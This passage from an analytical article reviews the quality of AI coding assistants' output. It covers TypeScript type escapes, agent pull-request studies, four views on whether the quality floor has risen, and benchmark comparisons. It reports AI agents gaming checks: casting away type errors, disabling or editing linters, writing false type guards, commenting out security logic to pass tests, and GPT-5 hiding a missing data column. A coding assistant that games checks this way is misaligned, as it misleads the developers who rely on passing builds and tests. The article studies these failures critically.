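    mailer.send(r.sendTo.toLowerCase(), `Thank you, ${r.name}`);
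  }
}
```

A bad repair can also satisfy the type checker without bypassing it. For example, `c.email ?? ""` passes the check by replacing a missing address with empty text, but this hides the error.

In Rust, an optional address has the type `Option<String>`, and the compiler won't accept it where the code needs a `String`. Calling `unwrap()` returns the string if there is one and stops the program if there isn't. The customers would still get no receipts, but the program would fail inside `makeReceipt`, on the line containing the false assumption. This makes `unwrap` less harmful than a TypeScript cast, which lets the program keep running with the bad value.

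Some compilers reject such shortcuts. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model writes pieces of a Scala program and the compiler checks each one before it runs. In one example, the program needs a user name and the model supplies `null`, Scala's value for something missing, which the compiler rejects if the language's strict setting for `null` is on. In another, the model handles red and green but omits blue, and the compiler reports the missing case.

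### Why the error message invites a workaround

The type checker's error about the receipt involves one line and two types. The cast adds two words to that line. The proper fix changes a type and two pieces of code in different files, and it depends on a decision by the shop that may not be recorded in the codebase. Both produce a clean build, so an assistant working towards that has no reason to prefer the harder fix.

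Assistants often face this choice. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that incompatible parameter types and missing imports were the two most common kinds of compilation error in model-written C, C++, Java and Rust.

Common ways of repairing such errors add to the problem. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model adds types to a program, the type checker Mypy examines the result, and the model uses the errors to try again until the program passes or the attempts run out. The prompt includes an instruction to choose types that make sense in the whole program, but a model could usually end the loop at once by declaring everything `Any`. A reinforcement learning reward for passing the type checker would have the same weakness.

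*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) tested a way to prevent type errors while a model writes TypeScript. The system blocks any token that could not lead to a well-typed program. This reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. But removing a type error often leaves the program wrong. When models wrote programs from scratch, the share that passed their tests on the first attempt rose by only 3.5% on average, perhaps partly because many programs already compiled without the system.

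It is harder to show that error messages cause the escapes in assistants' code, because models may also be imitating human programmers, who use `any` heavily. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, ran a linter on 305 TypeScript projects and found 79,735 violations of its rule against `any`, or about 261 per project. A model trained on public code therefore has many examples to imitate. Researchers could separate the two causes by checking agents' logs for escapes that appear right after an error.

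Agents can also clear type errors in bulk. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes an agent that resolved all 633 type errors in two company codebases totalling 81,000 lines. It took 20 minutes, while the manual work would take a day. The system compares the compiled code before and after its changes to confirm that the program's behaviour is the same. This is a good check against accidental damage, but it cannot distinguish a correct type from a cast, because the compiler deletes both. For example, the receipt program compiles to the same JavaScript whether it contains `c.email as string` or `c.email`.

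### How often agents use escapes

The best count so far is in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* by Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026). They started with about 39,000 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub contributions by agents and humans. They used a text search and then a GPT-4o classifier to find the ones that changed TypeScript types, which left 545 by agents and 269 by humans.

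Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the human average of 0.24. They also used more non-null assertions (the `!` operator) and more casts. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and OpenAI Codex added 2.34, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

Pull requests varied widely around these averages. The gap of 1.92 uses is 0.32 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. This suggests that many pull requests added few or no uses of `any`, while a minority added very many and raised the average. That minority matters more than the average for assessing the quality floor.

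Differences in pull request size are unlikely to explain the ninefold gap, even though Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request rather than per line. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' and humans' pull requests in the same dataset and found relatively small differences in the number of lines added. That comparison, however, covered all kinds of pull requests, not only those that change types.

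Selection is a more serious concern. The filters kept 5.3% of the human pull requests but only 1.6% of the agents', so the two groups may contain different kinds of work. The agents also used 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced type features per pull request, including safe ones, compared with 2.7 for the humans. An agent that writes a lot of type code will write more escapes even if it is no more careless. The researchers did not judge whether each `any` was justified. They downloaded the data in October 2025, so the results do not cover the models of 2026.

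Lee and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%, while they accepted 25.3% of the humans' and rejected 2.6%. That leaves 12% of the agents' pull requests and 72% of the humans' neither accepted nor rejected. Among those with a decision, maintainers accepted 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans', so the agents' higher overall acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers tolerate the escapes.

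Studies of pull requests in general also find that agents' are accepted less often than humans'. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reported acceptance rates of 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for humans. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Li and colleagues that also found lower acceptance for agents within the same popular repositories. These figures don't show how reviewers react to escapes, because an agent's pull request can fail for many other reasons.

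Other evidence is thin. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran linters and a security scanner on a far larger sample of 302,600 AI-written commits in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. But these rates cover all kinds of issues, from duplicate keys to security holes, so they can't be read as rates of type escapes.

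The harm from an average `any` is also uncertain. In the projects Bogner and Merkel studied, heavier use correlated only weakly, at 0.26, with more code smells (patterns that suggest poor design). It had no significant correlation with the share of commits that fixed bugs. This is compatible with the receipt example, because most escapes may be harmless while a few cause outages.

### Lint rules and how assistants can get around them

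A linter can reject these workarounds. The rule `no-explicit-any` reports each explicit `any`, and five related rules report places where code uses an `any` value unsafely, such as passing it to a function. By default, another rule bans `@ts-ignore` and allows `@ts-expect-error` only with an explanation, which can be as short as three characters.

None of these rules would catch the cast in the receipt program, because `c.email as string` contains neither `any` nor a comment. A separate typescript-eslint rule, `no-unsafe-type-assertion`, does report such casts. *Prompting*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, suggests a goal with a similar gap: the agent moves a codebase to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without explicit `any`. That is better than asking only for a clean build, but a codebase full of `!` and ignore comments would also meet the goal.

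An assistant can also disable the linter with a comment such as `// eslint-disable-next-line`, or edit the linter's settings. A subtler option is a false type guard, a function that is supposed to test a value's type:

```ts
function hasEmail(c: Customer): c is Customer & { email: string } {
  return true;
}
```

TypeScript accepts the declared result without checking that the function tests anything, so code that calls `hasEmail` first can treat the address as present even if it is missing. The function is as wrong as a cast, although it looks more careful.

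Reliable counts of how often assistants do these things are hard to find, but toolmakers evidently expect some of them. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* describes a check for suppression comments without a recorded justification, meant to ensure that AI assistants "cannot silently bypass quality gates". *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* reports a more drastic workaround, in which an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic.

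Many teams put the rules in the agent's instructions instead. The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* requires changes to pass the type checker and tells the model to avoid unnecessary casts such as `as any` and `as unknown as`, presumably because OpenAI had seen the model write them. The newer *Using GPT-6.2* describes the model's code as better than its predecessors' and suggests a coding prompt that doesn't mention casts. The omission is a weak sign of improvement, since the guide's prompts address behaviour that OpenAI observed in these models, but the guide gives no measurements.

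Written rules can also backfire. *Codex CLI for Python Type Safety* (2026), a blog post, proposes that agents never use `Any` without a `# type: ignore` comment explaining why. The explanation is helpful, but the comment is itself a way around the type checker and can hide a genuine error on the same line.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined the files in which projects keep instructions for agents. It confirmed 58 cases where the file repeated style rules that a linter would normally enforce, and treats this repetition as unnecessary. Rules against type escapes are also better kept in the linter, because agents often break written policies. This works best if the agent cannot edit the linter's settings and if the final check ignores comments that disable rules. ESLint, the linter that runs the typescript-eslint rules, has an option to ignore such comments.

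A total ban causes trouble when the checker is wrong, as when a library declares incorrect types. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that handles linter warnings in Java, uses one part to decide whether a warning is correct and another to then fix the code or suppress the warning. If the warning is false, the prompt tells the model to prefer a suppression comment that covers a single line, because a broader one could hide warnings about code added later. The same division would suit type errors. An agent would have to explain why the checker is wrong before adding an escape, and it would have no good explanation for the receipt program.

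## Four views on whether the floor has risen

Few people who use coding assistants deny that these tools sometimes write bloated code, hide errors or use casts to silence a type checker. People disagree about whether newer models do this less often, and whether the remaining failures do more or less harm. Most published opinion falls into four views, which overlap enough that some programmers hold two of them.

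### The floor is flat or has fallen

Jamie Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which builds credit-risk models for lenders. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2026, Twiss wrote that the main models stopped improving during 2025 and then began to decline. Twiss estimated that a task that might take ten hours by hand used to take about five with an assistant but now more often took seven or eight, or even longer, and reported sometimes going back to older models.

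Task time is an indirect measure of the floor because it includes the time a programmer spends finding and fixing the assistant's mistakes. Twiss's explanation is that failures have become harder to see. Code from older models tended to crash or contain a syntax error, so the programmer knew where to look. Newer models more often failed silently, as in Twiss's small test with a missing column of data. If a silent failure takes a day to find and a crash takes ten minutes, the floor can fall even as failures become rarer.

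Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from March 2026, argues on statistical grounds that the floor is flat. It reanalyses the merge rates in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) and finds that a flat line predicts them better than a rising one. The blogger concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. In a postscript, the blogger concedes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better, but notes that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully, and that people had also reported steady progress throughout 2025, when the merge rates showed none. In the newsletter *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the blogger admits to starting from this position, as a "pessimist" who will call a slight upward trend no trend.

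People were already making this complaint in early 2025, when the founder of a start-up that used language models to find security holes wrote that, apart from two small gains, no model since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a difference to the company's internal tests. Founders in other industries had reported the same lack of improvement, even though benchmark scores had kept rising. Those models are now several generations old, so the account is evidence only about that period.

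In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026), a more recent sceptic, rejects the idea that language models write decent code at all. Ewerlöf adopted these tools early and has built a harness, so the criticism comes from an experienced user. Ewerlöf accepts that nobody needs to read the code for proofs of concept, personal software or cyberattacks, but argues that in all other cases someone has to understand the code in order to take responsibility for it. This argument is more about how high the floor is than whether it has risen, since the floor could rise for years and still be too low for the code to be trusted.

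### The floor has risen

Many programmers report a sudden improvement in late 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collects these reports and dates the change to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out. One report is from Andrej Karpathy, who complained in October that models went too far to avoid exceptions, but wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited the models' higher quality, better coherence over long tasks and greater tenacity.

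Willison's explanation is that the models improved gradually until they crossed an invisible line and could solve many harder problems. This is plausible because a small gain on each step of a task can make the tool seem much better to the user. If a task has 20 steps and one bad step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks. At 99% per step, it will finish 82%.

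Several of the people in Willison's collection had expected to be disappointed. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, began with simple programs that collected data about YouTube videos and ended up rewriting scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in Rust. Woolf called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models from a few months earlier, and said they kept correctly completing tasks that would take a person months, even when the tasks were meant to break them. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had tried the tools periodically for two years and thought them garbage each time, until a trial in January 2026 produced a polished lighting application in a few days. The writer Paul Ford said the websites and apps an agent could now build in an hour were possibly flawed but credible.

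Some reports of task times contradict Twiss's. A senior engineer quoted in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* guessed that a week's task now took two days. The same article draws on a survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom described similar changes in their work.

These are mostly reports of what agents can now finish. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) deals more directly with where they still fall short. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, has long described AI as "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and oddly bad at others. After testing Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, he wrote that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". In one test, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a games console. It apparently had no public instructions to follow, so it read the code of two apps that control the keyboard and then wrote six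 games that worked on the first try.

The gaps Mollick still found were in taste and judgment. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model built a website in which Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them by itself. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model, the instructions or a difference in taste.

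### One kind of failure has replaced another

On this view, assistants' code works more often than it used to but is still unpleasant to read and maintain, or has become more so. Sebastian (2026), whose job at the software company Earendil was to find a way to measure sloppy code, states this view most clearly in *If coding is solved, what now?*. Sebastian grants that models write almost perfectly correct code but says they also add needless abstractions, duplicate existing code and make poor design decisions, because tests give training a clear signal about correctness and nothing comparable exists for sloppiness.

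Sebastian uses two measures from a benchmark called SlopCodeBench. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of needless code. Erosion measures how much of a program sits in a few large, tangled functions. Each function *f* gets a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths.

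Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with three paths and nine lines, and one large function with 16 paths and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 9 each, or 90 together, and the large one has a mass of 160, so erosion is 160 / 250, or 0.64. If a programmer splits the large function into five functions of 20 lines with four paths each, erosion drops to zero, even though the program behaves exactly as it did before.

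| Measure | Established projects | Agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| Erosion | 0.31 ± 0.17 | 0.68 ± 0.20 |

By both measures, the agents' code was about twice as bad as code from established projects. Some of Sebastian's own AI-written projects scored even worse, with verbosity up to 0.4 and erosion up to 0.75. These figures support the claim that correct code can be sloppy. They don't show whether it is getting sloppier, because they don't compare newer agents with older ones.

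LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) similarly reports that models make fewer syntax errors but still struggle with style, repository standards and complex project logic. A developer in mustaphah's Hacker News discussion *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026) gives the example of a Rust macro that GPT-5.4 wrote to extract column names from database queries. The macro worked well, but it took about 480 lines and was hard to follow. When the developer asked for specific simplifications, the new version was easier to follow but ran to more than 600 lines.

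Others who hold this view worry that the problem builds up over time. Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warned that agents lower the bar for what teams ship and discourage them from tidying old code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. The chief technology officer of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, observed that AI makes it easy to start a project but produces bloated code that slows later work.

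Twiss also thinks that one kind of failure has replaced another, but considers the new kind plainly worse. People who hold the replacement view doubt that there is a single answer to whether the floor is higher or lower. Suppose 30 of an older model's 100 changes don't work and another 10 work but are too convoluted to keep, while 10 of a newer model's 100 changes don't work and another 30 are too convoluted. A team that counts broken code will see its failures fall by two-thirds, but a maintainer who counts rejected changes will find 40 for each model.

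### Settings, instructions and review decide the floor

The last view focuses on the people using the model rather than the model itself. In *AI should help us produce better code*, Willison writes that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice", and argues that a team whose quality drops should find and fix the part of its process responsible. Willison points out that agents can also make repairs that most teams could not previously justify spending time on, such as renaming a badly chosen concept throughout a codebase or merging two features that do nearly the same thing. An agent can do this work in the background, and a programmer can discard the result if it is bad. After each project, teams can also add what worked to the agent's instructions.

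Willison therefore holds two of the four views: that the models improved sharply in late 2025, and that the quality of what a team ships still depends on the team. Ashworth is equally astonished by the new models, but thinks they make both good and bad programmers faster at producing work of the same quality as before.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, calls one version of this approach "harness engineering". According to Elezea's *AI should help us produce better code* (2026), this means that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the programmer should build something that stops it from ever making that mistake again. For an agent that keeps adding `as string`, that might be a lint rule that rejects such casts. In *Agentic engineering patterns*, paulund (2026) looks for faults in the harness before blaming the model. METR similarly cautions that the refusals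 in its merge-rate data don't establish a fundamental limit on what its agents can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, argues that good software comes from diligently following good engineering practices, and that anyone who skips them will get bad results. Language models can produce "convoluted garbage", Rašić writes, but people are also exceptionally bad at writing software, which is why they invented linters, type checkers and strict languages such as Rust. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Is AI Making Code Worse?*, likewise argues that code gets worse when nobody reads or improves it, no matter who wrote it.

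Zilberfeld and Dan Luu disagree on which practices matter. Zilberfeld wants people to read the code. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that he has seen a process with heavy testing and no review produce much better software than any process that relied on review. He spent a decade at Centaur, a hardware company where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Programmers wrote almost no tests by hand and did not review each other's code by default. Luu concludes from more recent work with agents that a reasonable setup around the model matters at least as much as having the newest model.

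### Where the four views part

The views differ on four questions. Some of the answers below follow from a view without its holders having spelled them out.

| View | What counts as a bad output? | What is the trend? | Does training cause the failures? | Can users prevent them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or fallen | Code a maintainer would refuse, especially if it fails silently | No gain through 2025, or a decline | Yes, according to Twiss, because it rewards code that users accept | Only in part, by reading everything or using older models |
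| Risen | Code that does not do the job | A sharp rise from late 2025 | It may have caused some, but newer training is removing them | Yes, and they have to do so less often |
| Replaced | Broken code and sloppy code, which need separate counts | Broken code is rarer, while sloppy code is as common or more so | Yes, because it rewards passing tests and not tidiness | Only with constant effort |
| Up to the user | Bad code that gets past a team's checks | It varies more between teams than between models | Perhaps, but a good setup can compensate | Mostly yes |

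The first question affects the answers to the others. Someone who counts finished tasks would probably call the order lookup that returns a price of zero when the database is down a success, while Twiss would consider it worse than a crash. The lookup is only five lines long, so it would barely affect a codebase's erosion score. A team whose linter rejects catch-all exception handlers would never ship it, so someone who thinks quality is up to the user would not count it against the floor.

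Part of the disagreement about the trend arises because the evidence covers different models. The merge rates that Entropic Thoughts analysed end with Sonnet 4.5, and the improvement in Willison's collection begins with the models released just afterwards. A direct test would have the same maintainers judge pull requests from 2025 and 2026 models without knowing which was which. If the floor is flat, they should reject the 2026 pull requests as often as the 2025 ones, for equally serious faults. If it has risen, they should reject fewer of the 2026 ones, and the worst should have less serious faults. If one kind of failure has replaced another, the reasons for rejection should shift from broken behaviour to poor structure. If the floor depends on users, changing the harness or the instructions should affect the results more than changing the model does.

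The views also lead to different expectations about training. If training causes the failures by rewarding whatever users accept or tests can check, faults should be concentrated in what those checks miss, and more of the same training should not remove them. Someone who thinks the floor has risen would expect each new generation of models to have fewer faults of every kind, including those that no test measures. Someone who thinks the setup matters most can accept either result, as long as a good harness keeps catching the faults.

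Whether users can prevent bad outputs depends partly on how long their precautions keep working. In *Failing Faster*, pragdave describes building an animation tool with Claude, using add-on instructions meant to enforce discipline. All the tests passed within an hour, and new features came quickly for a week. In the second week, each feature took longer to add, and fixing one thing would break another, even though pragdave had been reviewing the changes. Anyone who thinks sloppy code has replaced broken code would expect this to happen often, because each change can look acceptable by itself while the overall structure gets worse. Willison and Hashimoto would expect it to become rare once a team turns each failure into a permanent check.

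## How output quality has changed across model generations

Several groups have compared older and newer models using measures that are closer to code quality than test scores are. Their methods differ too much to combine the results into a single series, and only some of the results concern the worst outputs.

### Twiss's missing column

In a January 2026 article, Jamie Twiss used a small experiment to argue that newer models' failures are harder to notice. Twiss wrote a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column called `index_value`, which the table doesn't have, so Python stops with an error naming the missing column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. The fault is in the data, so no change to the code can correctly fix it. A good answer points this out or helps the user find the cause.

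GPT-4 never hid the problem. It explained in three runs that the column was probably missing, added code in six that would report the missing column, and once returned the program unchanged. In nine of its ten runs, GPT-4.1 printed the names of the columns that did exist, so that the user could check. GPT-5 made the error go away every time:

```python
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # original: stops with an error
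df["new_column"] = df.index + 1            # GPT-5's approach: runs
```

In pandas, the Python library used here, `df.index` normally holds the row numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the missing column was meant to hold a price index that starts at 104.2. The first result should be 105.2, but the repaired program returns 1, and every later calculation uses the wrong number.

The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is not due to chance. If ten of their 20 answers hid the fault and luck alone decided which model wrote them, all ten would come from the same model about once in 92,000 times. It is unclear how far the result applies beyond this one fault and prompt. The prompt asked for code without commentary, which ruled out the best answer, and GPT-4 gave that answer only by ignoring that instruction. A model that follows instructions more closely will therefore look worse here. The name `index_value`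 also makes the row index a tempting guess. ChatGPT couldn't open the file, while a coding agent could list its columns before changing anything.

Twiss gave no counts for Claude models but reported a similar pattern, in which newer versions sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it. The newest OpenAI model in the test came out in August 2025. The experiment is good evidence that a newer model can fail worse than its predecessor on a particular task. It can't show how common such tasks are or how models from late 2026 behave.

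### Maintainers' decisions on five models

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in real life. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest, all Python projects. The code came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, and addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each pull request came from. It counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject.

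Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the adjusted test score, with a standard error of 2.7. That gap is about nine standard errors wide, and it appeared in all three projects. METR also expressed the results as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success:

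| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% task length, by tests | 50% task length, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The lengths are rough estimates, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Each model beats the one before it on the tests, but the ranking based on maintainers' decisions follows release order much less closely.

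METR describes its evidence that adjusted merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores as weak. Merge rates improved by 9.6 points a year less (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

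The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches are more informative about the quality floor. METR ranks these reasons roughly by severity, from failing the tests, to not fixing the problem or breaking other code, to poor code quality alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the merge rate, but many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

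Between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the share of patches that a maintainer would refuse hardly changed, but the faults in those patches became less severe. Across all five models, the number of patches that failed the tests fell by about half, from roughly 65 to 32. The quality floor seems to have risen in terms of severity but hardly moved in terms of the share of patches a maintainer would refuse.

Memorization may explain some of this improvement. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions have appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorized the original fix will pass more tests, and maintainers may also like its code more, since their project accepted that fix.

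METR lists other limits. The study used one harness and gave the agents a single attempt. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But reviewing the same issue several times did not make the maintainers measurably harsher or more lenient.

### What five data points can show

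Entropic Thoughts bases its claim that models did not improve for over a year on these five merge rates. The blogger tested three descriptions of the rates by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each description to four models, predicts the fifth model's merge rate, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The score is the average squared error, which the post calls a Brier score, so lower is better.

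| Description of the merge rates | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |
| One step up, then constant | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Steady upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |

The typical error here is the square root of the score. The constant's typical error is the smallest, but only 1.4 points below the slope's, and all three descriptions are off by ten points or more.

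The spacing of the release dates also puts a fitted slope at a disadvantage in this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before any of the others, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fits a line to the four later models and extends it backwards over a longer period than they cover. A small error in the slope then becomes a large error in the prediction. A constant has no slope to extend, so it avoids this source of error whether or not the true trend is flat.

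METR's own figures imply a substantial rise. Let *g* be the yearly gain in test scores and *m* the yearly gain in merge rates before the adjustment. METR reports that the difference between the two was 15.5 points before the adjustment and 9.6 points after it:

*g* − *m* = 15.5

*g* − *m* / 0.68 = 9.6

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *m* ≈ 12.5. Adjusted merge rates therefore rose by about 18 points a year along METR's fitted line, compared with about 28 for test scores. But the merge-rate line depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model from 2024.

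Without that model, the data are too noisy to settle the question. With 95 tasks per model, two adjusted merge rates can differ by up to about 18 points by chance. This estimate treats the models' results as independent, but they attempted the same tasks, so the true figure is probably somewhat smaller. At METR's pace, the merge rate would rise by about 11 points in the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, so the data could not reliably distinguish steady improvement from none.

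The flat stretch is also shorter than the blogger's conclusion suggests. The post appeared in March 2026, but the last model in the data came out in September 2025, so the "year" without improvement consists of seven months with measurements and several months without any. The choice of models also matters, because the set mixes two companies and two sizes of Claude model. Five data points are enough to show that tests overstate how much of the code a maintainer would accept, but not to distinguish slow improvement from none.

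### FrontierCode from June to October 2026

Cognition's FrontierCode covers more recent models. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 original tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Lu and colleagues, the benchmark grades each solution against a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and the rest cover things like style and readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

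Here is an invented example with two solutions to the same task:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new feature works | Yes | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing features still work | Yes | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| The change leaves unrelated files alone | Yes | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| The tests are easy to read | No | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Names follow the project's style | No | 1 | Fail | Pass |
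| **Score** | | | **80%** | **0%** |

Solution B meets criteria worth 90% of the weight but still scores zero. Real blockers can be this strict. In the logging task, for example, a maintainer would reject a patch even though it printed exactly the right text.

The benchmark uses ordinary tests to check whether the code works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Other checks limit how many files and lines the agent may change. A language model judges qualities such as readability, which is a weak point because such judgments have matched human ratings poorly elsewhere. To reduce that risk, each task writer produces four solutions of different quality and checks that the grading separates them. Task writers also try to get a good score with deliberately bad code.

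Each model attempts every task five times at each available level of reasoning effort, and the published score is the average at whichever level did best. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the Main set, which contains the 100 hardest tasks. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. These sets overlap, so the scores for the separate groups of 50 follow by subtraction:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
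|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

The figures are approximate because the best effort level may differ between sets. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, came close to Opus 4.8 on the easiest tasks but fell far behind on the rest. A programmer who mostly gives an assistant easy tasks might see little difference between the two, but would see a large one on harder tasks.

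By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. That is 20 points higher than the score from four months earlier, but the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution on the internet. Without a score for the same model on both the original version and version 1.1, nobody can separate the improvement in models from the change in the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses only version 1.1 results on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page and lists version 2.0 separately.

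Comparing successive models on version 1.1 is fairer. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's own models improved from 42.0% for SWE-1.7 to 50.0% for SWE-2. Grok 4.6 scored 48.0% and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%, which is effectively no change. With 100 tasks, differences of a few points between models could easily depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Some of a difference may also come from the harness, the software around the model, which varies between models.

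Version 2.0, released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition reports scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
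| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The models are the same, so the drops reflect a harder benchmark, but their sizes vary widely. Models that scored similarly on version 1.1 scored further apart when the grading put more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring one. Models with similar scores on an easier benchmark can therefore differ greatly in how often they leave serious faults behind.

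Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and trains SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in what scores well on the benchmark and in the claim that software engineering is far from solved. It keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which makes outside checks difficult. But the results don't look especially self-serving, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among these eight models when Cognition published the harder version.

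The scores are also hard to compare with human work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the original or wanted something better. Many changes that the projects' maintainers accepted might therefore fail, much as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches.

### One large rewrite with human scores

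Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) includes human scores but has only one task. Every, a media company that also makes software, launched a document editor called Proof that kept crashing. The program stored a document's current text in several places, and each could overwrite the others. The task is to redesign this part of the program so that a single version of the document is authoritative, and to delete the code the new design makes unnecessary.

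In tests by Every in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. Opus 4.7 had come out less than eight weeks before Fable 5. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96.

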